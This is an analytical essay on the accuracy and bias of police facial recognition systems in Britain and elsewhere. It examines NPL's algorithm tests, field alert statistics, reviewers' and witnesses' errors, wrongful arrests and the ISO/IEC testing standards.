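The Home Office is replacing the Cognitec software with an algorithm from Idemia. It says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that it chose the algorithm in an open competition that took account of accuracy in its own tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test and nearly the same database. The right person ranked first in all 3,513 mated searches. These correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922 on Idemia's scale, while the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

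Idemia's algorithm is a clear improvement on Cognitec's. At settings where each had an overall FPIR of 2% to 3%, the rates for Black and white women were 9.9% and 0.1% with Cognitec, but 3.8% and 1.1% with Idemia. The upper bounds for zero false positives are unchanged, however, because both tests used the same people and number of searches. NPL also found the perfect range from the scores of the same images on which it then reported perfect accuracy. New people would probably produce a few scores outside that range.

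The gap between the two sets of scores leaves some room for a larger database. In the test, FPIR halved for roughly every 130 to 150 points added to the threshold. If that continued above the highest recorded score, FPIR at 3,500 would stay below 1% even in a database of 19 million images. But this extrapolates from clear portraits, and Dai and colleagues found that the highest scores between strangers can be much higher than most of the scores suggest. Poor stills could also push the right person's score below 3,500, and we can't measure how often from NPL's images.

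A Home Office spokesman told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". NPL found only that some settings produced no differences between groups on these images. At a threshold of 7,727, which gave an overall TPIR of 95%, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people and 92.5% of Black people. That difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. At a low threshold of 2,010, FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and gender weren't significant at that threshold. If the perfect range gives too few leads from real stills, police may again want a lower threshold, where false positives return. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on NPL's test and other evidence, and monitor the results in use.

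### Choices that change the result

#### Identical twins

The 401 volunteers included one pair of identical twins. Neither was mistaken for the other when both were in the database, because each twin's own portrait scored higher. But their scores against each other were in the range typical of two photographs of the same person, and NPL left those comparisons out of the non-mated results.

The zero error rates depend on leaving out the twins. If one twin's portrait had been removed from the database, a search for that twin would usually have returned the other's portrait as a false positive. The pair presumably supplied about 20 of the 3,914 probes, so including them could have raised FPIR at Cognitec's 0.90 threshold from zero to about 0.5%. Idemia's range of error-free thresholds would have shrunk or disappeared, because it exists only if every genuine match scores higher than every stranger.

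One pair of identical twins among 401 people isn't unusual. By Grother's figure, about 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins, and in this test 0.5% were. But both twins were in the test's database. In real life, a suspect's twin is there only if police have photographed the twin too. The tester should give the error rate with and without the pair, because including it would exaggerate the problem and leaving it out would hide it.

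#### Faces that the software can't find

NPL treated a failure to extract as a completed search that returned no candidates. This counts as a miss in a mated search and a correct result in a non-mated one. The rule hardly mattered in NPL's test, which had one failure among thousands of good photographs. With poor stills, dropping the failures would inflate TPIR, as does leaving out images that a quality gate rejects.

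The software also couldn't process some of the custody photographs used as reference images, so the database was slightly smaller than planned. NPL calls the effect negligible, which is right for false positives, since leaving out a few strangers makes little difference. But the volunteers' reference images were all new portraits made to the police standard, so the test couldn't measure how many suspects a search would miss because their custody photograph is unusable, as happened in Scotland.

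#### Eyes marked by hand

Cognitec's software lets an operator mark the eyes and run the search again. NPL did this for 28 probes whose first results looked wrong, for example because the software had found no eyes or had picked up a small face in the background. Without these corrections, TPIR with no threshold could have been as low as 99.1% (31 errors) instead of 99.91% (3 errors). The lower figure assumes that all 28 were mated searches that would otherwise have failed, so the real effect may have been much smaller.

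A trained police operator might also mark the eyes, so the corrected figure can be fair for a force whose staff do this routinely. But NPL knew who was in each picture and could recognise an anomalous result, which an operator searching for an unknown person often can't. A tester should decide in advance which images qualify for manual correction, and publish the results with and without it.

#### Many comparisons between groups

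A test of statistical significance at the 5% level will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when there isn't one. NPL's two main tables for Cognitec make 12 such comparisons, by gender, ethnicity, age, and gender within each ethnicity, for both TPIR and FPIR. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

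The simplest remedy is to divide 5% by the number of tests, so that a difference counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of chance alone producing a difference at least that large) is below 0.0042. NPL made no such correction and said that none was needed. The main findings would still be significant with it, since the differences by ethnicity in both rates and the difference in FPIR between Black women and Black men all have p-values below 0.001. The difference in FPIR between all women and all men (p = 0.025) would not be significant, and the difference by age (p = 0.005) would narrowly miss the threshold.

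NPL also picked thresholds for these comparisons at which the differences were large enough to analyse. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and white women 0.0%, but there were too few false positives for the difference to be statistically significant. Choosing the threshold before looking at the results would avoid suspicion that the tester picked it to show or hide a difference.

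### Testing on street video

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used much more realistic probes. In the summer of 2022, the same 401 volunteers had walked past police cameras during five real deployments of live facial recognition, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Each volunteer made about ten walks and had a barcode scanned on each one. From these scans, NPL knew how often the software should have recognised each volunteer, and could count the walks on which the software recorded no face.

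NPL ran the video through Corsight's software years after it was recorded, so this was a technology evaluation, but with images from real street cameras. The watchlist held 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89.3%, though it varied between deployments.

| Deployment, 2022 | Volunteers | TPIR | Standard error |
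|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 71 | 84.2% | 2.1 |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 60 | 91.0% | 2.3 |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 89 | 85.4% | 2.3 |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 136 | 93.3% | 1.3 |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 45 | 91.2% | 2.2 |

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) varied by 9 percentage points across deployments, slightly more than across ethnicity and gender, where it ranged from 86.5% for white men to 94.3% for Black men. Only the differences between deployments were statistically significant. On Oxford Street alone, TPIR differed by almost 7 points between days, so a police force can't rely on one day's test even for a single location.

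Each volunteer took part in only one deployment, so the effects of place and of people are hard to separate. More Black volunteers came on 28 July than on the other dates, and NPL says this contributed to the differences between groups. A better design would send the same volunteers to every site. The conditions were also fairly easy for face recognition. All five days were bright and sunny, and NPL's volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The results don't cover winter evenings, rain or people who avoid the camera.

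#### Seven false alerts from three people

At the same threshold, the software raised seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, an FPIR of 0.17%. NPL divides this rate by ten to predict about 1 false alert in 5,700 walks for a more realistic watchlist of 18,000. Three people caused all seven alerts. The rates for each group show that one Black woman caused five, on half of her walks, and an Asian man and a Black man caused one each.

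The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the usual interval of two standard errors either side would run from below zero to 0.43%. A rate can't be negative, and the method doesn't work with so few people. One alternative is to calculate an exact interval for the share of people who have a double on the watchlist. Three of the 401 people did, which gives a range of 0.15% to 2.2%. Those three triggered alerts on an average of 23% of their walks, and multiplying the range by 23% gives an FPIR between about 0.04% and 0.5%. For a watchlist of 18,000, the range is from about 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 2,000. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 23% as known.

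The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000. The software meets this for the volunteers as a whole, even at the upper end of the interval. For Black women, the result is inconclusive. One person in 60 gives a rate of about 1 in 1,200 for the watchlist of 18,000, but the upper limit is about 1 in 220.

NPL nevertheless counts the software as "equitable" at 55, because the differences in false alerts weren't statistically significant. With false alerts from only three people, hardly any difference could have been significant. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences became significant. The predicted rate for Black women rose to about 1 in 370, and NPL judged the software not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000. The lack of a significant difference at 55 therefore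 mostly reflects how few alerts there were. The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 63, 55 and 50 as the thresholds NPL considered, but gives the results on group differences only for 63 and 55.

### Two tests of the same software

Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, also had the University of Cambridge test it with nearly 200 volunteers during a live deployment, a design that combines features of a scenario and an operational evaluation. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the system correctly identified only about half of the people on the watchlist, against 89% in NPL's test. Differences in the cameras, the site, the instructions to volunteers and the threshold could all have contributed to the gap. A buyer who had seen only NPL's figure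 would have expected far more matches than the Essex system produced that day.

Cambridge found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the force suspended live use of the system after the study. NPL also found the highest TPIR for Black men, but its result wasn't statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because a real difference can be statistically significant in one sample but not in another.

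Cambridge again had very few false alerts. According to Briefly's news digest *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, the study counted six, four of them involving Black people, who made up 24% of the observations. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this, but called the result suggestive, not conclusive. If the six alerts were independent, chance would produce four or more involving Black people about 3% of the time. If one volunteer caused several of them, as happened in NPL's test, the evidence is weaker.

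Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong, given Cambridge's suggestive result and NPL's significant one at a threshold of 50. The force settled on a threshold of 55 after asking Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, whether to lower it to 51. He advised that identifying 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist wasn't necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

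The figure for false alarms seems to come from NPL's watchlist of 180,000, and would be about a tenth as high with 18,000 images. His advice still looks reasonable with the smaller list. Suppose 30,000 people pass the cameras and 20 of them are on the list. The lower threshold would add about seven false alerts and, on average, a third of one correct identification. With a watchlist of 1,800, it would add less than one false alert for the same gain, so the best threshold depends on the size of the list as well as on the software.

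Essex Police says Corsight has since improved the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups. If the force now uses the updated version, that version needs a new test, because neither study measured its error rates.

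## From system errors to errors in the field

Test results count errors per comparison or per search, but for someone police stop or arrest, the figure that matters is the share of the system's alerts or leads that are wrong. Even a system with low error rates can produce mostly wrong leads if few of the people police are looking for are in the database.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

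Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition at 43 locations between June and October 2026. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of all alerts, 3.1% were incorrect.

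Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert, about 1 in 153,000. It is close to the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in the field because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. The second is the chance that an alert is false, about 1 in 32, which is what an officer who has just received one needs to know. It is based on only nine errors, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

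The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces, 16% of the trial's total, but raised only 15 alerts, 5% of the total. Presumably few wanted people go to an agricultural show. At the trial's average false alert rate per face, a crowd of that size would set off about 1.5 false alerts, or a tenth of the 15.

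Essex Police has published similar counts, which Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* summarises.

| | Western Australia, June to October 2026 | Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 38 |
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | 383,356 |
| Alerts | 292 | 61 |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 | 1 |
| Incorrect, as a share of faces | 0.00065% | 0.00026% |
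| Incorrect, as a share of alerts | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| People on the watchlist who passed without an alert | Unknown | Unknown |

With one error in 61 alerts, the true share of false alerts could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%, so the table doesn't show that the Essex system was the more accurate one. Essex also had only one false alert in large part because its watchlists were short, with 1,322 identities between them. NPL measured the false alert rate of the same vendor's software at the threshold Essex later settled on. Scaled down to a list of 1,322 people, that rate predicts about five false alerts in 383,356 faces. Each deployment's list was presumably shorter than that, which would lower the expected number further. The field record is therefore good, but not much better than the laboratory test would predict.

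The rate of false alerts per face scanned becomes less informative as the number of scans grows. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, reports a consultancy's finding that police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces by late September 2025. Even 1,000 false alerts would be less than 0.01% of those scans.

### The people the cameras miss

An officer who speaks to the person an alert flagged can usually find out whether the alert was correct. A wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert leaves no record, so field counts include false alerts but not misses.

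Essex had 60 correct alerts. If the system finds 89% of the people on the watchlist who pass the cameras, as in NPL's test, about 67 of them passed and it missed 7. If it finds only half, as in the University of Cambridge's test, 120 passed and it missed 60. Essex's published table would look the same in both cases, so only a test with volunteers, like those two, can measure the share the system misses.

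### How often the suspect is in the database

In retrospective search, the share of leads that are wrong depends on how often the suspect has an image in the database. If a share $e$ of suspects do, it is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\text{FPIR}}{e\,\text{TPIR} + (1-e)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

Here a lead is a search that returns somebody above the threshold. The table applies the formula to 25,000 searches, about a month's use of the Police National Database. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 80% and the FPIR of 10% are assumptions. Nobody has measured either rate on the images that British police submit.

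| Suspects in the database | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14,000 | 750 | 5% |
| 40% | 8,000 | 1,500 | 16% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,250 | 53% |
| 2% | 400 | 2,450 | 86% |

The software is the same in every row. A police force that searches mostly for repeat offenders might be near the top of the table, while one that searches for first-time offenders or tourists might be near the bottom.

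The formula slightly underestimates errors because it leaves out mated searches in which the right person scores below the threshold and a stranger scores above it. If that happens in 10% of the misses, the 16% becomes about 18% and the 53% hardly changes.

One published figure allows a minimum estimate of the share of potential matches that contained only strangers, without using the assumed rates. Before police chiefs briefly raised the national threshold in 2024, 56% of searches returned a potential match, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey reported on. If 40% of suspects were in the database, at most 40 searches in 100 could have returned the right person, so at least 16 of the 56 potential matches, or 29%, must have contained only strangers. If 10% were in the database, at least 82% did. These figures describe the search results before an operator looked at them.

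Only 1.5% of Police Scotland's searches of the Police National Database gave a match or lead. (The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives totals that imply a rate of 12% for the national database of child abuse images, with 24 from 193 searches.) Suppose that every lead from the Police National Database was right. With a TPIR of 80%, only about 2% of suspects would have been in the database. If 40% were in it, the search and the operator together found fewer than one in 25 of those. Better software would do little in the first case and a great deal in the second. Both cases seem extreme, and the truth is probably somewhere between them.

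A police force could estimate $e$ from cases it solved without using face recognition to identify the suspect, by checking how often the suspect had a usable image on file at the time. This estimate would be better than none, but it would tend to be too high because solved cases probably involve a larger share of people already known to the police.

### Whether a reviewer catches the error

The usual reply, including from the Home Office, is that trained staff check every potential match. The protection this gives depends on how well people can compare a poor probe image with a clear custody photograph.

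*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 untrained students and university staff. Each participant saw 320 pairs of men's mugshots, half of Black men and half of white men, and had 15 seconds to say whether a pair showed the same person. The researchers left one image in each pair sharp. They shrank the other until the eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it. They chose difficult pairs, much like those in a candidate list, by using a recognition network to find different people with high similarity scores and photographs of the same person with low ones.

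| Pixels between the eyes | People: all pairs correct | People: same-person pairs | People: different-person pairs | Average certainty | Network: all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

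Reviewers' accuracy fell by almost half, but their certainty hardly changed. On the certainty scale, a plain yes or no scores 1 point, "probably" scores half a point and "unsure" scores none. A reviewer's confidence is therefore little help in deciding which reviews to trust.

People still had some ability at 10 pixels, although Merino and colleagues describe the result as chance level. They counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which random guessing between yes and no would never produce. The certainty scores limit how many "unsure" answers there can have been. Among people who answered yes or no, between 51% and 66% were right at 10 pixels, and between 36% and 51% at 5 pixels, which is no better than chance.

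At 5 pixels, the network accepted about two thirds of the pairs of strangers but only a fifth of the genuine pairs, whereas in Pangelinan's later tests on shrunken mugshots, false positives disappeared at that size. The network's odd result comes from only 32 pairs of each kind, so I would not draw conclusions from it.

The next table applies these rates to the earlier example to show how a review might change the leads. It starts from the 2,000 right and 2,250 wrong leads that the assumed system produces when 10% of suspects are in the database, and assumes that the reviewer keeps only leads that look like a match. The results are ranges because the number of "unsure" answers is unknown.

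| Review | Right leads kept | Wrong leads kept | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,250 | 53% |
| Probes with 30 pixels between the eyes | 1,280 | 240 to 720 | 16% to 36% |
| Probes with 10 pixels between the eyes | 880 | 450 to 960 | 34% to 52% |

Review helps, at least with the better images, but it leaves hundreds of wrong leads and discards a third to a half or more of the right ones.

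#### Trained reviewers and long lists

Police operators have more training than students and no 15-second limit, so they should do better, though how much better is uncertain. In an older test that Merino and colleagues describe, 17 forensic experts judged 94% to 99% of pairs correctly with the best surveillance images, but 45% to 54% with the worst. Training apparently helps people use the detail in a picture but can't make up for missing detail.

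A list is harder to review than a single pair. In a 2015 experiment, professional examiners looked at the eight passport photographs that a search had ranked highest among more than a million, and made the correct detection about 70% of the time. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues review this work in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, and also cite a 2018 study in which reviewers of longer lists found the right person less often and raised more false alarms. A 2024 study found that newer algorithms make the reviewer's task harder, because the strangers they return look more like the probe. An agency that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its reviewers will perform as well as before.

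The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how a review can go wrong. A shop camera had recorded a theft, and the Michigan State Police searched a still from the footage against about 49 million images with two vendors' algorithms. An analyst had rated the image quality as poor. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ninth, while the other didn't return him. His current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. The analyst nevertheless saw several features that seemed consistent between Williams and the man in the still, and sent Williams's name to the investigators.

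The two lists contained evidence that Williams was not the thief. If he had been, his newer photograph should probably have ranked high as well, and a second algorithm might have found him. Neither sign is conclusive when the probe image is poor, but a reviewer who looks only for shared features has no reason to notice them.

### Why a witness tends to confirm the error

In many of the known cases, police then put the candidate's photograph in a line-up. Argueta and colleagues tested in 2026 what happens when the candidate is innocent. A total of 104 students completed 622 line-ups between them. Before each one, a student studied a photograph of a "culprit" and sorted eight other pictures by whether they showed him, which took one to five minutes. After a short break, the student saw six mugshots one at a time and could pick one or none.

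Five of the six were fillers, people police in a real case would know to be innocent. The sixth was either the culprit or the stranger a network had ranked first when searching for the culprit in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

| Sixth photograph | Line-ups | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
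| Top stranger from 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top stranger from 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top stranger from 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller databases, students who picked somebody chose the top stranger only a little more often than if they had picked at random among the six. With the largest, they chose him about twice as often. The top stranger's average similarity score with the culprit also rose, from 0.18 with the smallest database to 0.41 with the largest.

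The Dillon line-up had the same weakness, because the resemblance that leads the software to a suspect also makes him look familiar to the witness. The witness's pick would be much stronger evidence if police had found the suspect some other way, such as through a fingerprint. Police also have no reason to doubt the pick, since it seems to confirm their lead, whereas picking a filler would be an obvious mistake.

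If police held such a line-up for each of the 4,250 leads in the earlier example, and witnesses behaved like these students, the witnesses would pick about 1,100 right suspects and 450 innocent ones. About 29% of the suspects picked would be innocent, compared with 53% of the original leads. If the innocent suspects looked as unlike the culprit as the strangers from the smallest database did, the share would fall to 14%. A witness's pick is therefore evidence, but it is weaker evidence when the database is larger. Williams's photograph came from a database about 2,000 times as large as the largest in the experiment.

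The data only weakly support another of Argueta and colleagues' conclusions, that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a scale of 1 to 10, confidence averaged 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three database sizes, and only the difference between 5.4 and 6.2 was statistically significant. These averages also include students who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the innocent candidate alone. Students who picked somebody when the culprit was present were more confident, averaging 7.5.

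The rise from 9% to 20% is less certain than the sample of 622 line-ups suggests. The experiment used only eight culprits, and only six of them in the condition with the largest database, so one or two striking look-alikes could account for much of the increase. Two of those six had not appeared in the first half of the experiment. The statistical tests also treat the line-ups as independent, which they weren't. An increase fits everything else known about large databases, but the exact figure could easily change with other faces.

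Real witnesses may do worse than the students, who looked at clear photographs for several minutes and recognised the culprit only 55% of the time. Police could avoid much of the problem by holding a line-up only when they have other evidence against the candidate. Indiana now requires this by law after a face recognition search.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

When the Home Office published NPL's finding of bias in the national search software, its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID* said police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check whether they did, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026.

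HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the statement accompanying the report, calls retrospective search a valuable tool when police use it properly. But some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a few cases where officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

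A Home Office survey of 779 people who use the Police National Database is consistent with this. Biometric Update reports that about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Nearly two thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and those who did may differ from the rest. But they run the searches, so one would expect them to know more than the investigators who receive the results.

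The confidence in procedures was therefore at least premature. The inspection doesn't show how often the procedures failed. HMICFRS could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and many forces didn't have enough information to judge how well they used the technology.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC gives the results for England and Wales:

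- 2 forces audited the correct number
- 10 audited more than they had to
- 7 had not appointed an auditor
- 2 had an auditor who couldn't access the database
- 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

This is a missed opportunity, because the audit could measure the share of leads that are wrong, a figure nobody has. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so a 1% sample would contain about 3,000. If between 14% and 56% of those returned a potential match, as they did at the two national thresholds, auditors would have 420 to 1,700 leads. That is enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within about 5 percentage points, as long as the auditors draw the sample at random and record what became of each lead.

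### Counting wrongful arrests

Without such a figure, the best-known evidence is a list of cases. The ACLU counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the US by 2026. Argueta and colleagues name nine in which a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. The people arrested include Robert Dillon, Robert Williams, Jalil Richardson and Chris Gatlin. A North Carolina television station reported Richardson's arrest in 2026. According to a local news report, Gatlin left jail 17 months after the victim raised doubts.

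In Porcha Woodruff's case, also from Detroit, several checks failed in a row. A search with a still from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then put her old driving licence photograph in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't mentioned pregnancy when describing the culprit. Prosecutors dropped the charges, though Woodruff later lost her lawsuit against the police.

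In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the cases of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden, London, who ended up in court.

These cases prove that the harm is real and show how it happens, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of arrests that followed a search, which US police don't publish nationally, and the number of those arrested who were innocent, which nobody knows. Most of the known cases came to light because somebody had an alibi, a lawyer or a reporter covering the case. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to a minor theft to get out of jail wouldn't be among them.

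Dividing the two British cases by 300,000 searches a year would give a nearly meaningless rate of 1 in 150,000, because the cases come from more than one year's searches, most searches don't lead to an arrest, and the count includes only cases that became public.

Changes in the count are hard to interpret too. In early 2025, Merino and colleagues reported at least seven known US cases, and the number has roughly doubled since. Errors may have become more common, but police may also be running more searches, or lawyers may have got better at finding out when a search led to an arrest, which police reports don't always mention. Three of the nine cases with line-ups come from Detroit. That could reflect bad practice there, or the attention that the first case drew to the city.

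In each of the nine cases on the list, a witness as well as the software picked the wrong person, and in several, police skipped checks that might have cleared the suspect. A better algorithm would have prevented some of these arrests, and police might have prevented others by calling to check an alibi.

### What police gain

The case for face recognition also rests mostly on counts and examples. Western Australia's police made 122 arrests during their trial, identified 146 registered sex offenders and found 10 people whose welfare they wanted to check. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man whom police identified within 10 minutes and arrested within 24 hours, which allowed them to protect the victim. In another of its cases, a retrospective search identified Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties and went to prison for seven years.

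An admission to 79 burglaries is much stronger confirmation than a witness's pick from a line-up. Speed also matters, because a violent offender whom police find in a day rather than a month has less time to attack someone else. HMICFRS adds that when police can search for a face themselves, they have less need to publish the picture in a media appeal, which exposes the person in it, guilty or not, to the public.

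But successful cases, like wrongful arrests, are weak evidence because someone chose them. The number of arrests doesn't show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many a court later convicted. Biometric Update reports that forces generally couldn't show inspectors that retrospective search had improved their performance. It may have, but most forces had never collected the figures.

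The share of all leads, including wrong and unresolved ones, that independent evidence later confirmed would settle more of the argument than any other figure. It would also help judge reforms. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit, and *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that the city was changing its practice after the wrongful arrests. The number of known wrongful arrests could fall afterwards just because police ran fewer searches. To learn whether the new rules work, Detroit would have to compare the share of confirmed leads before and after the change, and also check how many correct leads it had lost because of the rules.

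## Reporting error rates: standards, law and a model report

An error rate helps only the people who see it. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their national search software was biased, but the country's data protection regulator didn't find out until late November 2025. Police were running about 25,000 searches a month, so they ran some 350,000 in between.

### The late disclosure and the regulator's audits

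The Home Office commissioned the test of the software in winter 2023 and published the results on 4 December 2025. The next day, a deputy commissioner at the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She did not say the delay broke any rule. The APCC (2025), the association of elected police commissioners, notes that the results came out alongside a government consultation on police use of face recognition.

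The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) called on all police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist. By August the regulator had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. It was monitoring cases of harm from incorrect matches in the Police National Database. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 recommendations in full and 14 in part. Police are to set standards for image quality, check accuracy regularly, log their searches and state how they reduce bias. Neither summary mentions publishing error rates, either overall or for each kind of image.

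The regulator also audited London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 11 recommendations on live recognition and 18 on retrospective search, including all three urgent ones. For example, the auditors couldn't confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep probe images.

These audits assess data protection, so a good rating is little evidence of accuracy. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that Essex Police got a "reasonable" rating for live recognition. The force had already paused its live deployments because of possible problems with accuracy and bias.

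### What the testing standards require

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the ISO/IEC 19795 series on biometric testing. A test conforms to Part 1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (second edition, 2021), only if the tester plans, runs and reports it according to the standard's requirements. The reporting clause covers the test details, failures to capture a usable image, error rates, and performance across factors the tester controlled.

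But Part 1 applies to every kind of biometric system, including fingerprint and voice recognition, and leaves out tests specific to one kind, so it doesn't list the conditions that a face recognition test must include. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) could correctly describe its test of Corsight's software as conforming to the standard, although all the video came from five sunny days.

ISO/IEC also warns that FPIR isn't meaningful for a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates. A police force that searches without a threshold should instead report how often the right person appears on the list, and how long the list is. The definitions are easy to mix up, and until a correction in September 2024, a note in the standard itself defined TPIR as one minus FPIR instead of one minus FNIR. Under that formula, a system with no false alarms would have a perfect TPIR even if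 it missed people it should have found.

Part 2, ISO/IEC (2007, amended 2015), requires a full description of the protocol for technology and scenario evaluations. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Evaluation methodology for environmental influence in biometric system performance* (2015) comes closer to requiring results by condition. It has the tester establish a baseline and compare performance in other environments with it. However, it covers only scenario and operational tests, and it leaves the choice of conditions to other documents.

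#### Differences between groups

Part 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*, first published in October 2024, sets requirements for reporting performance differences between groups, defined for example by sex, age, ethnicity or skin lightness. It mentions that pose, makeup and glasses are relevant but doesn't discuss them. A tester can therefore follow it closely without publishing anything about low-resolution stills.

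Part 10 offers several ways to express a difference between groups, and the choice has a large effect. Two error rates of 10% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points or by a factor of 2. With more than two groups, a tester can divide the highest rate by the geometric mean of all $n$ rates:

$$\frac{\max_i \text{FPIR}_i}{\left(\text{FPIR}_1 \times \text{FPIR}_2 \times \cdots \times \text{FPIR}_n\right)^{1/n}}$$

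At a lenient threshold of 40, NPL measured FPIRs for Corsight's software that ranged from 0.24% for white women to 10.24% for Black women. The highest rate is 43 times the lowest, but only about 6 times the geometric mean of the six groups. The first ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate. If that rate were twice as high, the lowest would be the white men's 0.35%, and the ratio of highest to lowest would fall to 29, while the ratio to the geometric mean would fall only to 5.4. At a threshold of 55, three of the six groups had no false alerts, so the lowest rate and the geometric mean are both zero and neither ratio can be calculated. The simplest solution is to report every group's rate, with the number of people it is based on, so readers can compare them.

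Both parts are under revision. ISO/IEC (2026) is a draft of the next edition of Part 1, registered in April, with the same scope as the current one. Work on a new Part 10 began in January 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

### NIST's report cards and the British limit on false alerts

The report card that NIST publishes for each algorithm in its search tests is the closest existing model for reporting error rates by condition. It gives a separate miss rate for each set of images, at stated false positive rates. But vendors enter these tests voluntarily, and the algorithm they submit may not be the version in a customer's product, so a police force has to ask its vendor which NIST entry, if any, matches the installed software.

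In England and Wales, the College of Policing tells forces to record the hit rate and false alert rate of live face recognition and report both to the senior officer responsible for it. In most situations, false alerts should amount to no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras.

This limit is loose. Essex's cameras scanned 383,356 faces and raised 60 correct alerts and one false one. They could have raised 383 false alerts and still met the limit, though about 86% of all alerts would then have been wrong.

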